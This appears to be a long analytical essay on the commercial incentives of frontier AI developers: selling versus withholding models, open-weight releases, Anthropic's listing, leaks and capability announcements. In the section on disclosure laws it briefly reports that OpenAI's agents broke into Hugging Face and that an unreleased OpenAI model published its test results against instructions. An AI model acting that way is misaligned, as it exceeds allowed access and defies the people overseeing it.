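Some customers also switch quickly to a rival. OpenAI's share of business spending, compared with Anthropic's, rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% in the weeks after it launched GPT-6, then fell back to the mid-30s. The Journal drew these figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models in one place, so they probably overstate how easily a typical company switches. But Anthropic's own growth also slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz attributes much of this to a period when its models worked less well in practice while OpenAI's were impressive, though he also mentions seasonal effects. In both cases, sales seem to have responded within a few months to the quality of the newest models.

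A small game shows how commercial pressure can push developers to release models they would rather keep to themselves. Two developers each have a strong new model and must decide at the same time whether to sell it. The invented numbers below show what a developer gets, depending on its own choice and its rival's.

| | Rival sells | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 40 | 100 |
| Withhold | 15 | 60 |

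If the rival sells, a developer earns 40 by selling and 15 by withholding. If the rival withholds, the developer earns 100 by selling, because it gets the whole market, and 60 by withholding. Selling earns more whatever the rival does, so both developers sell and get 40 each, although they would get 60 each if both withheld. This is called a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that sole use of its model for research is worth 50 to each developer. This figure includes only the research value that the developer would lose by selling. A developer that withholds its model then earns 65 if its rival sells and 110 if its rival also withholds. In both cases it earns more than it would by selling, so both developers withhold their models.

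Both developers still sell if the research value is below 25, and both withhold if it is above 40. In between, each wants to do the opposite of the other. At 30, for instance, a developer whose rival sells earns 45 by withholding and 40 by selling. If the rival withholds, the developer earns 90 by withholding and 100 by selling. So one developer ends up selling while the other concentrates on research.

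Sole use is worth less if the rival sells an equally good model, an effect the game has so far left out. Suppose the value of sole use then falls from 50 to 20. A developer that withholds earns only 35 if its rival sells, so selling is better, but withholding still earns 110 if the rival also withholds. Two outcomes are now stable, both developers selling and both withholding, and which one occurs depends on what each expects the other to do.

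The game also happens only once, while real developers release several models a year. If each developer withheld until the other first sold, and then sold forever, breaking the truce in the original game would gain 40 once (100 instead of 60) and lose 20 in every later round (40 instead of 60). Let d be how much a developer values the next round relative to the current one. The truce holds if

20d / (1 − d) ≥ 40

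which requires d to be at least two-thirds. That may sound easy for a company planning a decade of compute, but one short of cash could value the next round less. Each would also have to notice when the other broke the truce, and an explicit agreement to keep products off the market could violate competition law.

A third developer makes a truce even harder. If it sells a comparable model, the other two each face a rival that sells, whatever they do between themselves. Anthropic's position on slowing down AI development follows a similar logic. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

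Developers also have more than two options, including a restricted release. A developer with a large lead has different payoffs from one that is behind, and neither knows exactly how strong the other's unreleased model is. The numbers also leave out a release's harms and benefits to anyone other than the two companies.

### Whether outsiders can create more value

Four of Field's interviewees said another reason to sell is that customers can find uses for a model that its developer can't. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, fewer than half the number of customers in its $100,000 group. Suppose an insurer can save $10 million a year with a model and pays $3 million for access. The developer gives up $7 million that it had no realistic way of earning itself.

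Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, written for the research institute Epoch AI in 2025, that research and development accounts for only a modest part of past productivity growth, so automating it would be worth less than automating the much larger amount of ordinary work. They also argued that a researcher's job involves much more than abstract reasoning, so by the time AI can do all of it, AI should be able to do much of everyone else's work too. If they are right, a developer that saves its best model for research is passing up the larger market. Both later co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work across the economy, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

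The best reply is that value to the economy is different from value to one developer. AI research may produce little income directly but still affect who gets the income from everything else. Suppose broad automation will eventually earn AI developers $1 trillion in profit, and one developer expects to get 30% of it. If keeping its best model to itself for six months would raise that share to 34%, withholding the model is worth $40 billion, even though all the profit comes from broad automation. The developer should withhold the model if selling it during those six months would earn less than that. If its share would rise by only one percentage point, selling is better as long as it would earn more than $10 billion.

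The order in which AI automates different jobs also matters. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a large part of the developers' own work was automated early. Erdil and Barnett could fairly answer that writing code is only one part of research. But the sales figures don't prove them right either, because PYMNTS attributes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI partly to its coding tool, and software is the one trade that an AI developer knows as well as its customers do.

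I find the reply a persuasive argument for using a strong model inside the company, but a less persuasive one for refusing to sell it.

### Giving the weights away

Some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. The developer may still make money in other ways. Alibaba, for example, gives away many of its Qwen models and sells hosting and access to them through its cloud business. Free models can also attract programmers, whose improvements and complaints help the developer build the next version.

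Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, work out when this pays. In their model, a developer has a general-purpose model with starting performance a, and chooses an openness level w. A value near 0 means that it sells limited access, and 1 means that it releases everything. A specialist company then adapts the model and raises its performance to b. The two share the revenue, which equals b, but the developer can only collect its negotiated share, s, on the closed portion. On the open portion it gets a smaller reputational benefit, e. Running the model costs c per unit of performance, and the more open the model is, the more of this cost the specialist pays. Leaving regulation aside, the developer receives

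(ew + s(1 − w))b − aw − c(1 − w)b

where the middle term is the cost of documenting and releasing the model. The specialist finds improvements cheaper when the model is more open, and chooses

b = a + w(1 − s(1 − w) − cw) / 2

The amount that the specialist adds doesn't depend on the model's starting performance, a. Being open therefore adds a lot to a weak model, relative to its starting performance, but little to a strong one, whose developer also gives up more income. With s = 0.5, e = 0.1 and c = 0.01, a developer whose model starts at a = 0.05 earns about 0.045 if the model is half-open and about 0.025 if it is almost closed. At a = 1, the developer loses 0.15 with the half-open model and earns 0.49 with the almost closed one.

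Qiu and colleagues thus predict that developers will keep their stronger models closed, selling access but keeping the weights, and they show that this prediction fits past releases. The result depends partly on the assumption that opening a model costs more when it performs better, though in this example closing the stronger model would be preferable even without that cost. Releasing nothing earns zero in their economic model, so a developer does it only when every form of release would lose money, for instance because of heavy regulatory penalties. The economic model leaves out rival developers and internal research, so it can't show whether a company would withhold an AI model to stay ahead.

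Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, investigated why companies release open models, using data on 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI, covering July 2023 to October 2025. They scored each model's openness on six features, including its weights, licence and training data. They measured adoption by counting the developers who built on each model every month on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.

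They first estimated how a model's openness affects its adoption by developers. With openness and quality both scored from 0 to 1, the effect of openness was 6.453 − 14.923 × quality. More openness attracted more developers to a model of median quality (0.169), but the effect fell to zero at a quality of about 0.43 and was negative for the best models in the data. They suggest that strong models need expensive hardware, so most people benefit less from being free to download them.

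They then estimated how adoption affects the next version. A hundred more downstream developers were associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the successor's quality. This is substantial, since the average model scored around 0.25, but the estimate comes from only 62 pairs of successive models.

To infer what companies gain from openness, they assumed that each one opens its models until the cost of opening them slightly more equals the benefit:

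marginal cost = short-run benefit + long-run benefit

Companies that release open models can benefit in the short run from money paid by current adopters, such as hosting fees, and in the long run from the value of better future models. The short-run benefits covered less than half of the costs, so the companies appear to release open models mainly for the long-run benefits. Only Qwen had a clearly positive short-run benefit, which fits Alibaba's cloud business.

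The result depends heavily on how Jamison and Yu inferred the costs, which they had no direct measurements of. They first set the short-run value of an adopter at 2.5, ignored long-run benefits, and found the costs that best explain how open the models are. They then took these costs as given and re-estimated the short-run value at about 0.03, more than 80 times smaller than the figure used to calculate the costs. When they tried feeding the new value back into the first step, the calculation became unstable. Starting from 1 or 5 instead of 2.5 greatly changed the size of the estimates, but the long-run share remained larger than the short-run share. They also acknowledge that their short-run and long-run measures are close to scaled versions of each other, which makes the two hard to separate. The broad conclusion is plausible, but the "less than half" estimate is unreliable.

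Both papers suggest that open release suits lagging developers more than leading ones. It can still put pressure on the leaders to sell, because each month they withhold a model leaves them less time to sell it before a free one catches up.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. A listed American company has to publish its accounts every quarter, so anyone who might buy its shares can see a slow quarter. Investors had discussed valuing Anthropic at roughly $2 trillion. Some put its value at about $1.5 trillion after it disclosed financial details at an investor event, but a rise in the shares on their first day brought it back to around $2 trillion. Forrester expects the listing to force Anthropic to choose between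 its research plans and results for public investors.

However, public shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's seven co-founders, who together control 50.1% of the vote, and a trust with no financial stake in the company elects four of its seven directors (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

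This protects the founders from being replaced after a bad quarter, but not from the other effects of a low share price. The company would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money, and staff who own shares would be poorer, which could make it easier for rival developers to hire them. The founders' wealth is in the company too, and they can't sell most of it immediately because their lock-up lasts up to a year.

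Disclosure laws can make a company publish information it would prefer to keep private. Anthropic redacted its total compute commitments on 26 October and published the figure a week later. Competitors can now see how much Anthropic spends on serving customers, how profitable those customers are and how quickly their spending has grown. Rivals can use these figures to judge which business is worth entering, though not to learn how to build a better model.

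Securities law does not require a company to announce every technical advance, but it does bar insiders from trading on important information that the public lacks. Anthropic's employees, other than the founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Those who know about an unreleased model that would clearly move the share price may have to wait to sell until the company announces it, which gives them a financial reason to want the news out.

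## Leaks by insiders and by accident

An employee who knows about an unreleased model can tell a reporter, mention it to a friend at a rival company, or take the knowledge to a new job. Information can also leak by accident, which is what happened in two of the best-documented cases, at Anthropic and xAI.

How much a leak helps a rival depends mostly on whether it gives away news, methods or access, and on whether the developer can stop it.

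| Route | What usually gets out | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Staff talk to reporters | News | Very little |
| Someone publishes files by mistake | News, or methods if the files include code | Take them down, though copies may remain |
| Someone exposes a password or key | Access | Cancel it |
| Staff of different developers talk to each other | News and some methods | Very little |
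| Staff change employer | Methods | Sue, if they took documents |
| Outsiders or staff steal files | Methods, and in the worst case weights | Prosecute, but not make the secret a secret again |

Remarks to staff can reach the press within weeks. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), OpenAI was reportedly preparing a model codenamed "Spud" in March 2026. The model had finished pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and Sam Altman had told people inside the company that it could "really accelerate the economy". A rival could work out from this roughly how far along OpenAI was, but not how to build the model.

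### The Mythos files and the Claude Code release

Anthropic publishes its blog with off-the-shelf software that made every uploaded file public unless the user changed a setting. By March 2026, close to 3,000 unpublished files had built up in a store that anyone could search. Most were leftover images, banners and logos, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* that the files also included the draft announcement of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, and details of a private retreat for European chief executives.

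Two security researchers separately found and reviewed the files. When the magazine Fortune told Anthropic about them on 26 March, the company closed the store to the public and blamed "human error" in the configuration. It also confirmed that it was testing a new model with a few early customers, which it called "the most capable we've built to date".

In the draft, Anthropic said it had finished training the model, which was larger than its Opus models and scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. It also wrote that the model was very expensive to run and that organisations defending against cyber-attacks would get early access. The Decoder later described two versions of the draft, one with the name Mythos and the other with Capybara. Someone had changed the name throughout the second version except in the subtitle.

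The most useful detail for rivals was probably that the model was much better as well as bigger and more expensive, which suggests that building larger models still improved performance. That would help a company decide whether to train a larger model of its own. Anthropic's confirmation also helped, because a draft of unknown origin could have been a hoax or an abandoned idea. Rivals learned nothing from the leak about the training data or methods.

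Anthropic had written the leaked post for publication, and it announced the model in April. Because of the leak, it lost control over the timing and at most a few weeks of secrecy.

Five days later, Anthropic mistakenly uploaded the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool, to a site where programmers share software. It had meant to upload only the finished program. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reported that the leak contained around 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files. A similar error had exposed an early version of the tool in February 2025.

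This leak revealed methods. Some of Claude Code's ability comes from its "harness", the software around the model that directs its use of other programs and limits what it may do. A competitor could study the harness and improve its own, or programmers could build a free version. They would still need a model to put inside it, and the leak did not include Claude's weights. But the code contained further signs of the new model, so a leak of methods can also confirm news about a model.

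### An exposed key at xAI

In 2025, an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left an API key in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. An API key is a string of characters that lets anyone who has it send requests to a company's servers as if they were the account's owner. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially adapted models, including an unreleased version of xAI's Grok model and some that appeared to have been trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla.

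GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for exposed keys, sent the employee an automatic warning on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. xAI told GitGuardian to submit the problem through a bug-reporting programme, and a few hours later the repository disappeared. The first warning had gone only to the employee who made the mistake, which may explain the delay of almost two months.

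While the key still worked, a rival who had it could have tested models that xAI had not announced, or collected their answers for distillation. The rival could also have learned something from the models' names, one of which included "spacex" and a date. KrebsOnSecurity did not report that anyone did any of this. A developer can cut off access immediately by cancelling an exposed key, which it can't do with an exposed file, but it can't take back answers that someone has already saved.

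### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but not the public or the FBI. Its executives reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

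The public found out more than a year later, through a New York Times report based on leaks from two people familiar with the incident. The report also ran in the Star-Advertiser as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too*.

A forum like this can be more useful to a capable rival than it sounds, because engineers tell each other which approaches worked and which failed, and a company usually leaves the failures out of what it publishes. A lone hacker without thousands of chips could not do much with this information, though, and nobody has shown that the information reached another developer.

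The incident belongs to an earlier period of AI security. By 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were already tightening control over their technical operations, and OpenAI had put a former head of the National Security Agency on its board. But the long silence still matters when counting leaks. Thefts that the victim keeps quiet about or never notices do not appear in the public record, so the known cases are a minimum.

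### What an insider knows

An employee does not know everything about their own company and may know little about its competitors. Buck and Anders tried to measure the advantage of being an insider in *How useful is the information you get*, an essay for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The estimates in it are Buck's.

Buck compared two imagined ways of learning more, taking a job at a frontier developer and having a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise know some months later, including rumours. He guessed that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead. Staff he asked at AI companies gave a similar figure on average, though he had not done a proper survey.

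This is a small advantage, partly because Buck is an unusually well-informed outsider. He talks to employees of frontier developers all the time, and some have told him what seemed to be important company secrets. He also valued information by how much it would help make AI safe. A rival's engineer would care more about training methods, which Buck ranked as the least important of the three kinds of inside knowledge he considered, so his estimate is a poor guide to what the same information would be worth to a competitor.

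He also guesses that a technical employee knows enough to close more than half of the gap between what a researcher like him knows and what the company's chief executive knows. If he is right, the number of people who could leak something important is closer to the number of technical staff than to the number of executives.

Sometimes the advantage is much longer than 2.5 months. OpenAI waited a long time before releasing GPT-4, and it had an early form of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, at least ten months before releasing it. Buck and Anders think developers can't hold a model back for as long now, because competition makes them release it soon after testing.

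Rumours spread some of this knowledge. Some developers are good at following rumours about their competitors, and Buck often hears gossip about one company from friends at another. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew DeepMind's results on balancing model size and training data before DeepMind published them, although it is unclear from the essay whether they had heard about the results or worked them out themselves.

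Gossip does not reliably spread secrets to rivals, however. Buck had heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals already knew about the training method behind o1.

### How long secrets last in other industries

Nobody has measured how quickly AI developers learn each other's secrets. The usual baseline is a 1985 study by the economist Edwin Mansfield, who collected data from 100 American firms. He found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months. Details of how a new product or process worked generally leaked within about a year.

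The details get out faster than the decision, but the two delays are measured from different points. The delay for the decision starts when the firm decides to go ahead, and the delay for the details starts when it has developed the product. If a project took three years, rivals would usually know about it by the halfway point.

Estimates of how long decisions take to leak are less reliable than they look. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen (2021), in *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System*, studied a 2014 survey that put Mansfield's questions to small and medium-sized firms in Flanders. In trial interviews, firms could easily say whether a decision had leaked but struggled to say even roughly how long it took, so the researchers mostly ignored the timing. They found that firms whose research decisions leaked were more likely to face imitation.

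A rival that knows about a product still has to work out how to make it. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reviews an earlier study of 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitators spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had practical experience that its rivals lacked.

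These averages give a rough way to work out what a leak is worth. Let T be the number of months that the first developer needed, and r the fraction of that time that a rival needs to copy the result. A rival that starts on the day of release will be rT months behind. If a leak lets it start e months earlier, its lag is

rT − e

If T is ten months and r is 0.7, a rival without a leak ends up seven months behind, and three months' warning cuts that to four. But a rival that starts early can't yet study the finished product, so it will probably work more slowly. If r rises to 0.9, the rival ends up six months behind, only one month better than with no warning. News that includes methods helps a rival more because it keeps r low.

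AI secrets probably spread faster than the pace Mansfield found, because there are few companies, they hire from the same small group of people, and many of those people know each other. But the evidence for this is mostly stories like Buck's. If AI secrets did spread at Mansfield's pace, leaks would hardly matter, because developers release several models a year and a method that took a year to reach a rival would often be out of date when it arrived.

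### Talk between rivals

Engineers have long helped their counterparts at competing firms. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) explains that much of the know-how an engineer needs is too specialised to have been published and takes time to work out alone, so the person most likely to have the answer is an engineer at a competitor.

*Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms* (Schrader, 1990) surveyed 294 technical managers in the American steel industry. In the previous year, 85% had received a request for specific technical information from someone at another firm, and 83% had provided some. Of those who received requests, 2% had never helped.

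Schrader argues that this is often trade rather than leakage. A manager whose new casting machine won't start phones someone at another mill who has the same machine, and owes a favour in return. The firm that helps may lose very little, especially if the caller could have found the answer elsewhere. The loss also depends on what the firms compete on. Steelmakers competed on quality, so helping a rival improve its quality hurt the firm that helped. Advice that cut a rival's production costs did little harm, because steel prices did not depend much on those costs.

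The distinction between tips about cost and tips about quality probably doesn't carry over to AI, because a frontier developer can spend what it saves on more research. If a friend's tip reduces the compute needed for a training run by 20%, the company can do 25% more training with the same chips, so the tip also helps it build a better model. AI researchers still have reasons to trade small favours, such as help with a software fault that both companies would have fixed within a week, but there is less that they can safely share.

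### Staff who change employer

Researchers who change jobs take everything they remember with them, including which experiments failed. California, where most American frontier developers have their headquarters, does not enforce contracts that ban employees from joining a competitor. The former employer can still sue if someone takes documents or uses its trade secrets.

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While working for Google, he had ties to two Chinese technology companies and copied confidential files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. This was a theft of methods, because the files described the infrastructure for training models.

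Employees' moves between American developers have produced lawsuits, but these are harder to win because, although a download leaves a record on the old employer's computers, usually only the new employer knows whether it used the information. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to obtain xAI's secrets. In February 2026, a judge dismissed the first version of the complaint because it had not adequately alleged wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to file another.

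Lawsuits can still have an effect. Agarwal, Ganco and Ziedonis (2009) used patent citations to trace the knowledge of inventors who changed jobs in the American semiconductor industry. Departing inventors took less of a firm's knowledge to their new employers when the firm had a reputation for enforcing its patents in court. The effect was particularly strong when the new employer was a start-up, and about as large in California as in other states.

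AI developers may benefit less from this. A patent describes an invention in public, so its owner can check whether a competitor is using it. Much of what a departing AI researcher knows is unpublished, and if a competitor uses it, the former employer may never see the code.

### Bets on release dates

Prediction markets let insiders profit from a secret without telling anyone directly. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a company releases a certain model by the end of the month trades at 30 cents. An employee who knows the model will be released by then can buy the contract and make 70 cents on each one. If they buy enough, the price rises, and anyone watching the market can guess that someone has inside information.

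The price rise is a weak signal, because a confident outsider can move a small market as easily as an insider can. It also reveals only news, usually just a launch date. That may help a rival plan its own launch, but it won't help it build a model.

In February 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. It did not say which bets the employee had made, so the case does not show whether they gave away a release plan.

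### What secrecy costs inside the company

The simplest protection is to tell fewer people. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a small chance, p, of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. If n people know it, the chance that it gets out is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A secret is likely to leak before long if enough employees know it, even if each of them is very trustworthy. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, a secret shared by 1,000 people has a 63% chance of leaking within a year. The chance is under 10% if 100 people know it and about 1% if ten do.

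Developers divide their staff into compartments to some extent, but this also makes it harder for colleagues to help each other. If a company splits 1,000 researchers into ten closed teams of 100, only about a tenth of all possible pairs can still discuss their work freely. One team may spend a month on a problem that another has already solved. Compartments can also make the company's own AI models less useful. A model that helps with research is more useful when it can read all of the company's code and results, but giving it that access undoes part of the separation.

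How much these restrictions disrupt research depends on which secrets they cover. A release date is easy to restrict because few researchers need it to do their jobs, but a training method that half of the research staff use every day is much harder to confine.

Confidentiality agreements and dismissals can make people afraid to speak about things that are not trade secrets. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, sent its board a memo after the 2023 intrusion, arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, by his account for leaking other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI said that his security concerns had not led to his departure and disputed his description of the incident.

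Outsiders can't tell who was right, and other employees may not have been able to either. An employee who doesn't know whether the company will treat a concern as a warning or a breach may well say nothing.

Accidental leaks are much easier to prevent than leaks by insiders. Keeping uploaded files private by default would not have slowed Anthropic's research, and cancelling an exposed key would not have slowed xAI's. A developer can fix these weaknesses without deciding how much openness among its staff to give up.

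### What outsiders would not otherwise learn

Some leaks benefit the public. Because of a leak, people who protect computer networks could read from the evening of 26 March 2026 that Anthropic had a model it considered far ahead of any other in cyber-attack skills. Otherwise they would have waited for the company's announcement in April. That wait would have been short, but a developer with no plans for an announcement could have kept quiet for much longer.

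Current laws might not have forced it to speak. The quarterly risk summaries that large developers send to California under SB 53 are confidential. Transformer reports that an earlier version of the bill would have made them public, but that legislators dropped the requirement because the companies opposed it. A single adviser in the state's emergency office reviews the summaries, and the law sets no minimum standards for their contents.

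Kwon and Casper compared the main rules as they stood in January 2026. This table gives the parts that matter most for leaks.

| Law | Serious incidents | Whistleblowers | What the authorities learn about internal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Report within 15 days | Protects certain employees | Confidential risk summaries, without the test data behind them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report within 72 hours | No protections of its own | Similar summaries, plus a register of developers but not of their internal models |
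| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Report at any stage of a model's life | Not part of the comparison | Mainly a general safety framework, with a detailed report due when a model goes on the market |

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. From 2028, SB 315 in Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans, but not whether the plans are good.

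California's whistleblower protections under SB 53 cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. The employee must have good reason to think that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, and must report it to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. SB 53 does not protect an engineer who tells a newspaper that an impressive model exists.

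Incident reporting also has gaps. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a legal expert quoted by Transformer thought that none of the three state laws would have required a report. Models have also leaked internal material themselves. Transformer describes an unreleased OpenAI model that published its test results against instructions, and OpenAI disclosed the incident at least ten weeks later.

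Leaks are a poor substitute for proper reporting. The leaker chooses what to reveal and may misunderstand it or have a grievance, and the public usually can't check the claims. A company with talkative staff will look worse than one whose staff keep quiet, even if both behave the same way. But an incomplete account is still better than having nobody outside the company and a small state office know about a dangerous model.

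That argument applies much better to news about a model than to the methods used to build it. The public can learn that a model exists, roughly what it can do and whether it has caused harm without learning how to build one. A short public statement could have conveyed most of what people learned about risk from the xAI key and the Claude Code files, and both gave competitors something they could use.

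Charnock and colleagues propose that developers make such statements themselves. Developers would publish general information about what their internal models can do, what they use them for and how they supervise them, and share sensitive details only with regulators or trusted auditors. A developer could wait to disclose how an internal model relates to the ones on sale, so that rivals would not learn of a new training run months before the resulting model's release.

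Even a general statement can help or provoke competitors. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer reports moving a large share of its compute to internal use, its rivals may feel that they have to speed up their own research. They suggest giving such figures to regulators in private. The public would then know less, but regulators could at least ask questions without waiting for a leak.

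## Public boasting about capabilities

Developers also disclose capabilities on purpose, through public boasts that announce what a model can do before outsiders can use or check it. Most of the prominent boasts of 2026 were about mathematics, where a company can publish its model's results without releasing the model.

### Who an announcement is for

A company makes no sales from a model that nobody can buy, so announcing it helps only if it changes what people think of the company. Investors are the most obvious audience. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician suggested that OpenAI's results might support the idea that its models are close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at almost any mental task. That could help the company before its planned stock-market listing. OpenAI said it wanted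 to "enable further progress in mathematics", and it could have had both motives.

Researchers choosing between two employers can't try either one's unreleased models before they sign, but an announcement that one company's model has solved a famous problem gives them some idea of what they would work with. Such an announcement also helps a business about to sign a two-year contract, which will depend on the supplier's next model as well as the current one. But a business without a contract may wait for the better model, so a developer can also lose sales by announcing early.

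Governments that think a developer is ahead may be more willing to consult it or buy from it, but they may also become alarmed. When an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky compared it to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of enriched uranium, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

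Developers aim some announcements at each other. OpenAI started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two problems of the same standing. Sam Altman admitted that the rumours concerned Anthropic's models: "We were curious if ours could do it too." Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI did not intend to claim the $1 million prize and presented the solution as evidence of how quickly its systems were improving.

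### Why researchers speak when the company might prefer silence

A researcher who announces a result gains a reputation they can take to their next job, while the company bears most of the cost of alerting its rivals. Suppose a researcher owns 0.01% of the company, and a famous result would add $1 million to their future earnings. If the announcement costs the company $2 billion, the researcher loses $200,000 on their shares and comes out $800,000 ahead. They would lose money overall only if the announcement cost the company more than $10 billion.

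Credit also tends to go to whoever publishes first, so waiting is risky for the researcher even when it does the company no harm. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the Riemann proof, finished it late on a Sunday, four days before Anthropic's shares began trading. He asked Dario Amodei whether he could announce it, and published it that Friday, the day after the listing. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) quotes him calling the timing "horrible". He wrote that there had been "a constraint to respect" and that the decision not to wait any longer was his alone.

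Alpöge did not say what the constraint was, though American rules on what a company may say while selling shares would fit. Anthropic did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the claim for its article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. Since Alpöge had used an unreleased version of Claude, the company could presumably have stopped him, so it must at least have tolerated the announcement. But his account suggests the urgency came from him.

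### Cheaper finance at the price of helping rivals

The standard economic theory of this trade-off comes from Sudipto Bhattacharya and Jay Ritter's 1983 paper *Innovation and Communication*. In their model, a firm needs outside money to develop an invention, but investors don't know how promising its research is. The firm can convince them by disclosing part of what it knows, but its competitors read the same disclosure and become more likely to finish first. Firms with better knowledge disclose more of it, so investors can use what a firm discloses to judge how much it is withholding.

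Suppose a company is really worth $600 billion, investors value it at $500 billion, and it wants to raise $10 billion. (Both values include the new money.) Without an announcement, it has to sell a 2% stake that is really worth $12 billion, so the existing owners give away $2 billion. If an announcement raises the valuation to $600 billion, the company sells only 1.67%, which is worth the $10 billion it receives.

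More generally, let V be the true value, M the investors' valuation and F the money raised. The announcement saves the existing owners

F × V/M − F = F(V/M − 1)

which is $2 billion in this example. The announcement pays only if the help it gives to rivals reduces the company's value by less than that. Two billion dollars is a third of one percent of what the company is worth, so even a small loss of its lead could make silence the better choice.

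The saving grows with the amount raised. With the same undervaluation, a company raising $80 billion, about as much as Anthropic did in its listing, would save $16 billion. A company raising nothing would save nothing, so the theory predicts that developers boast most just before they need money. Anthropic published its Riemann announcement a day after the listing, too late to get this benefit. If the news would have raised investors' valuation by even 1%, publishing it before the listing would have been worth roughly $800 million to the existing owners.

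A company that raises money from a few large investors can also show them the model privately. This brings most of the financial benefit of a public boast, and rivals learn nothing unless someone talks. The need to raise money therefore explains boasts near a public share sale, when the company can't show every buyer the model privately, better than it explains the many boasts at other times.

Investors also have to believe the announcement. A weaker company worth $400 billion could falsely claim the same breakthrough and persuade investors that it is worth $600 billion. It could then sell 1.67% of its shares, really worth $6.7 billion, for $10 billion. Its owners would be $3.3 billion better off than after an honest sale, so lying is profitable unless the expected penalty for getting caught is higher. Investors who know this will discount every company's claims, including true ones.

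The firms in Bhattacharya and Ritter's 1983 model avoid this problem by disclosing actual knowledge, which a weaker firm doesn't have. Similarly, a company can't publish a correct proof of an unsolved problem unless a person or an AI model has found one. But a proof reveals almost nothing about how the company trained its AI model. It therefore helps rivals less than the disclosures in the 1983 model do, which makes mathematics an unusually safe subject to boast about.

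### From the Olympiad to unnamed breakthroughs

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each company's model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. OpenAI announced its result on the day of the closing ceremony. It had used an experimental model that it didn't expect to release for months, and three former medallists had graded the answers. Google DeepMind announced its result two days later, after the contest's own graders had marked its answers.

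Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said his company had waited because the organisers wanted experts to verify the results and the students to have their celebration first. OpenAI staff said an organiser had asked them to wait only until after the ceremony, and that they had done so. The two companies' scores were identical, and OpenAI, whose result had the weaker check, got the first headlines by publishing two days earlier.

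That October, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on 11 more. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

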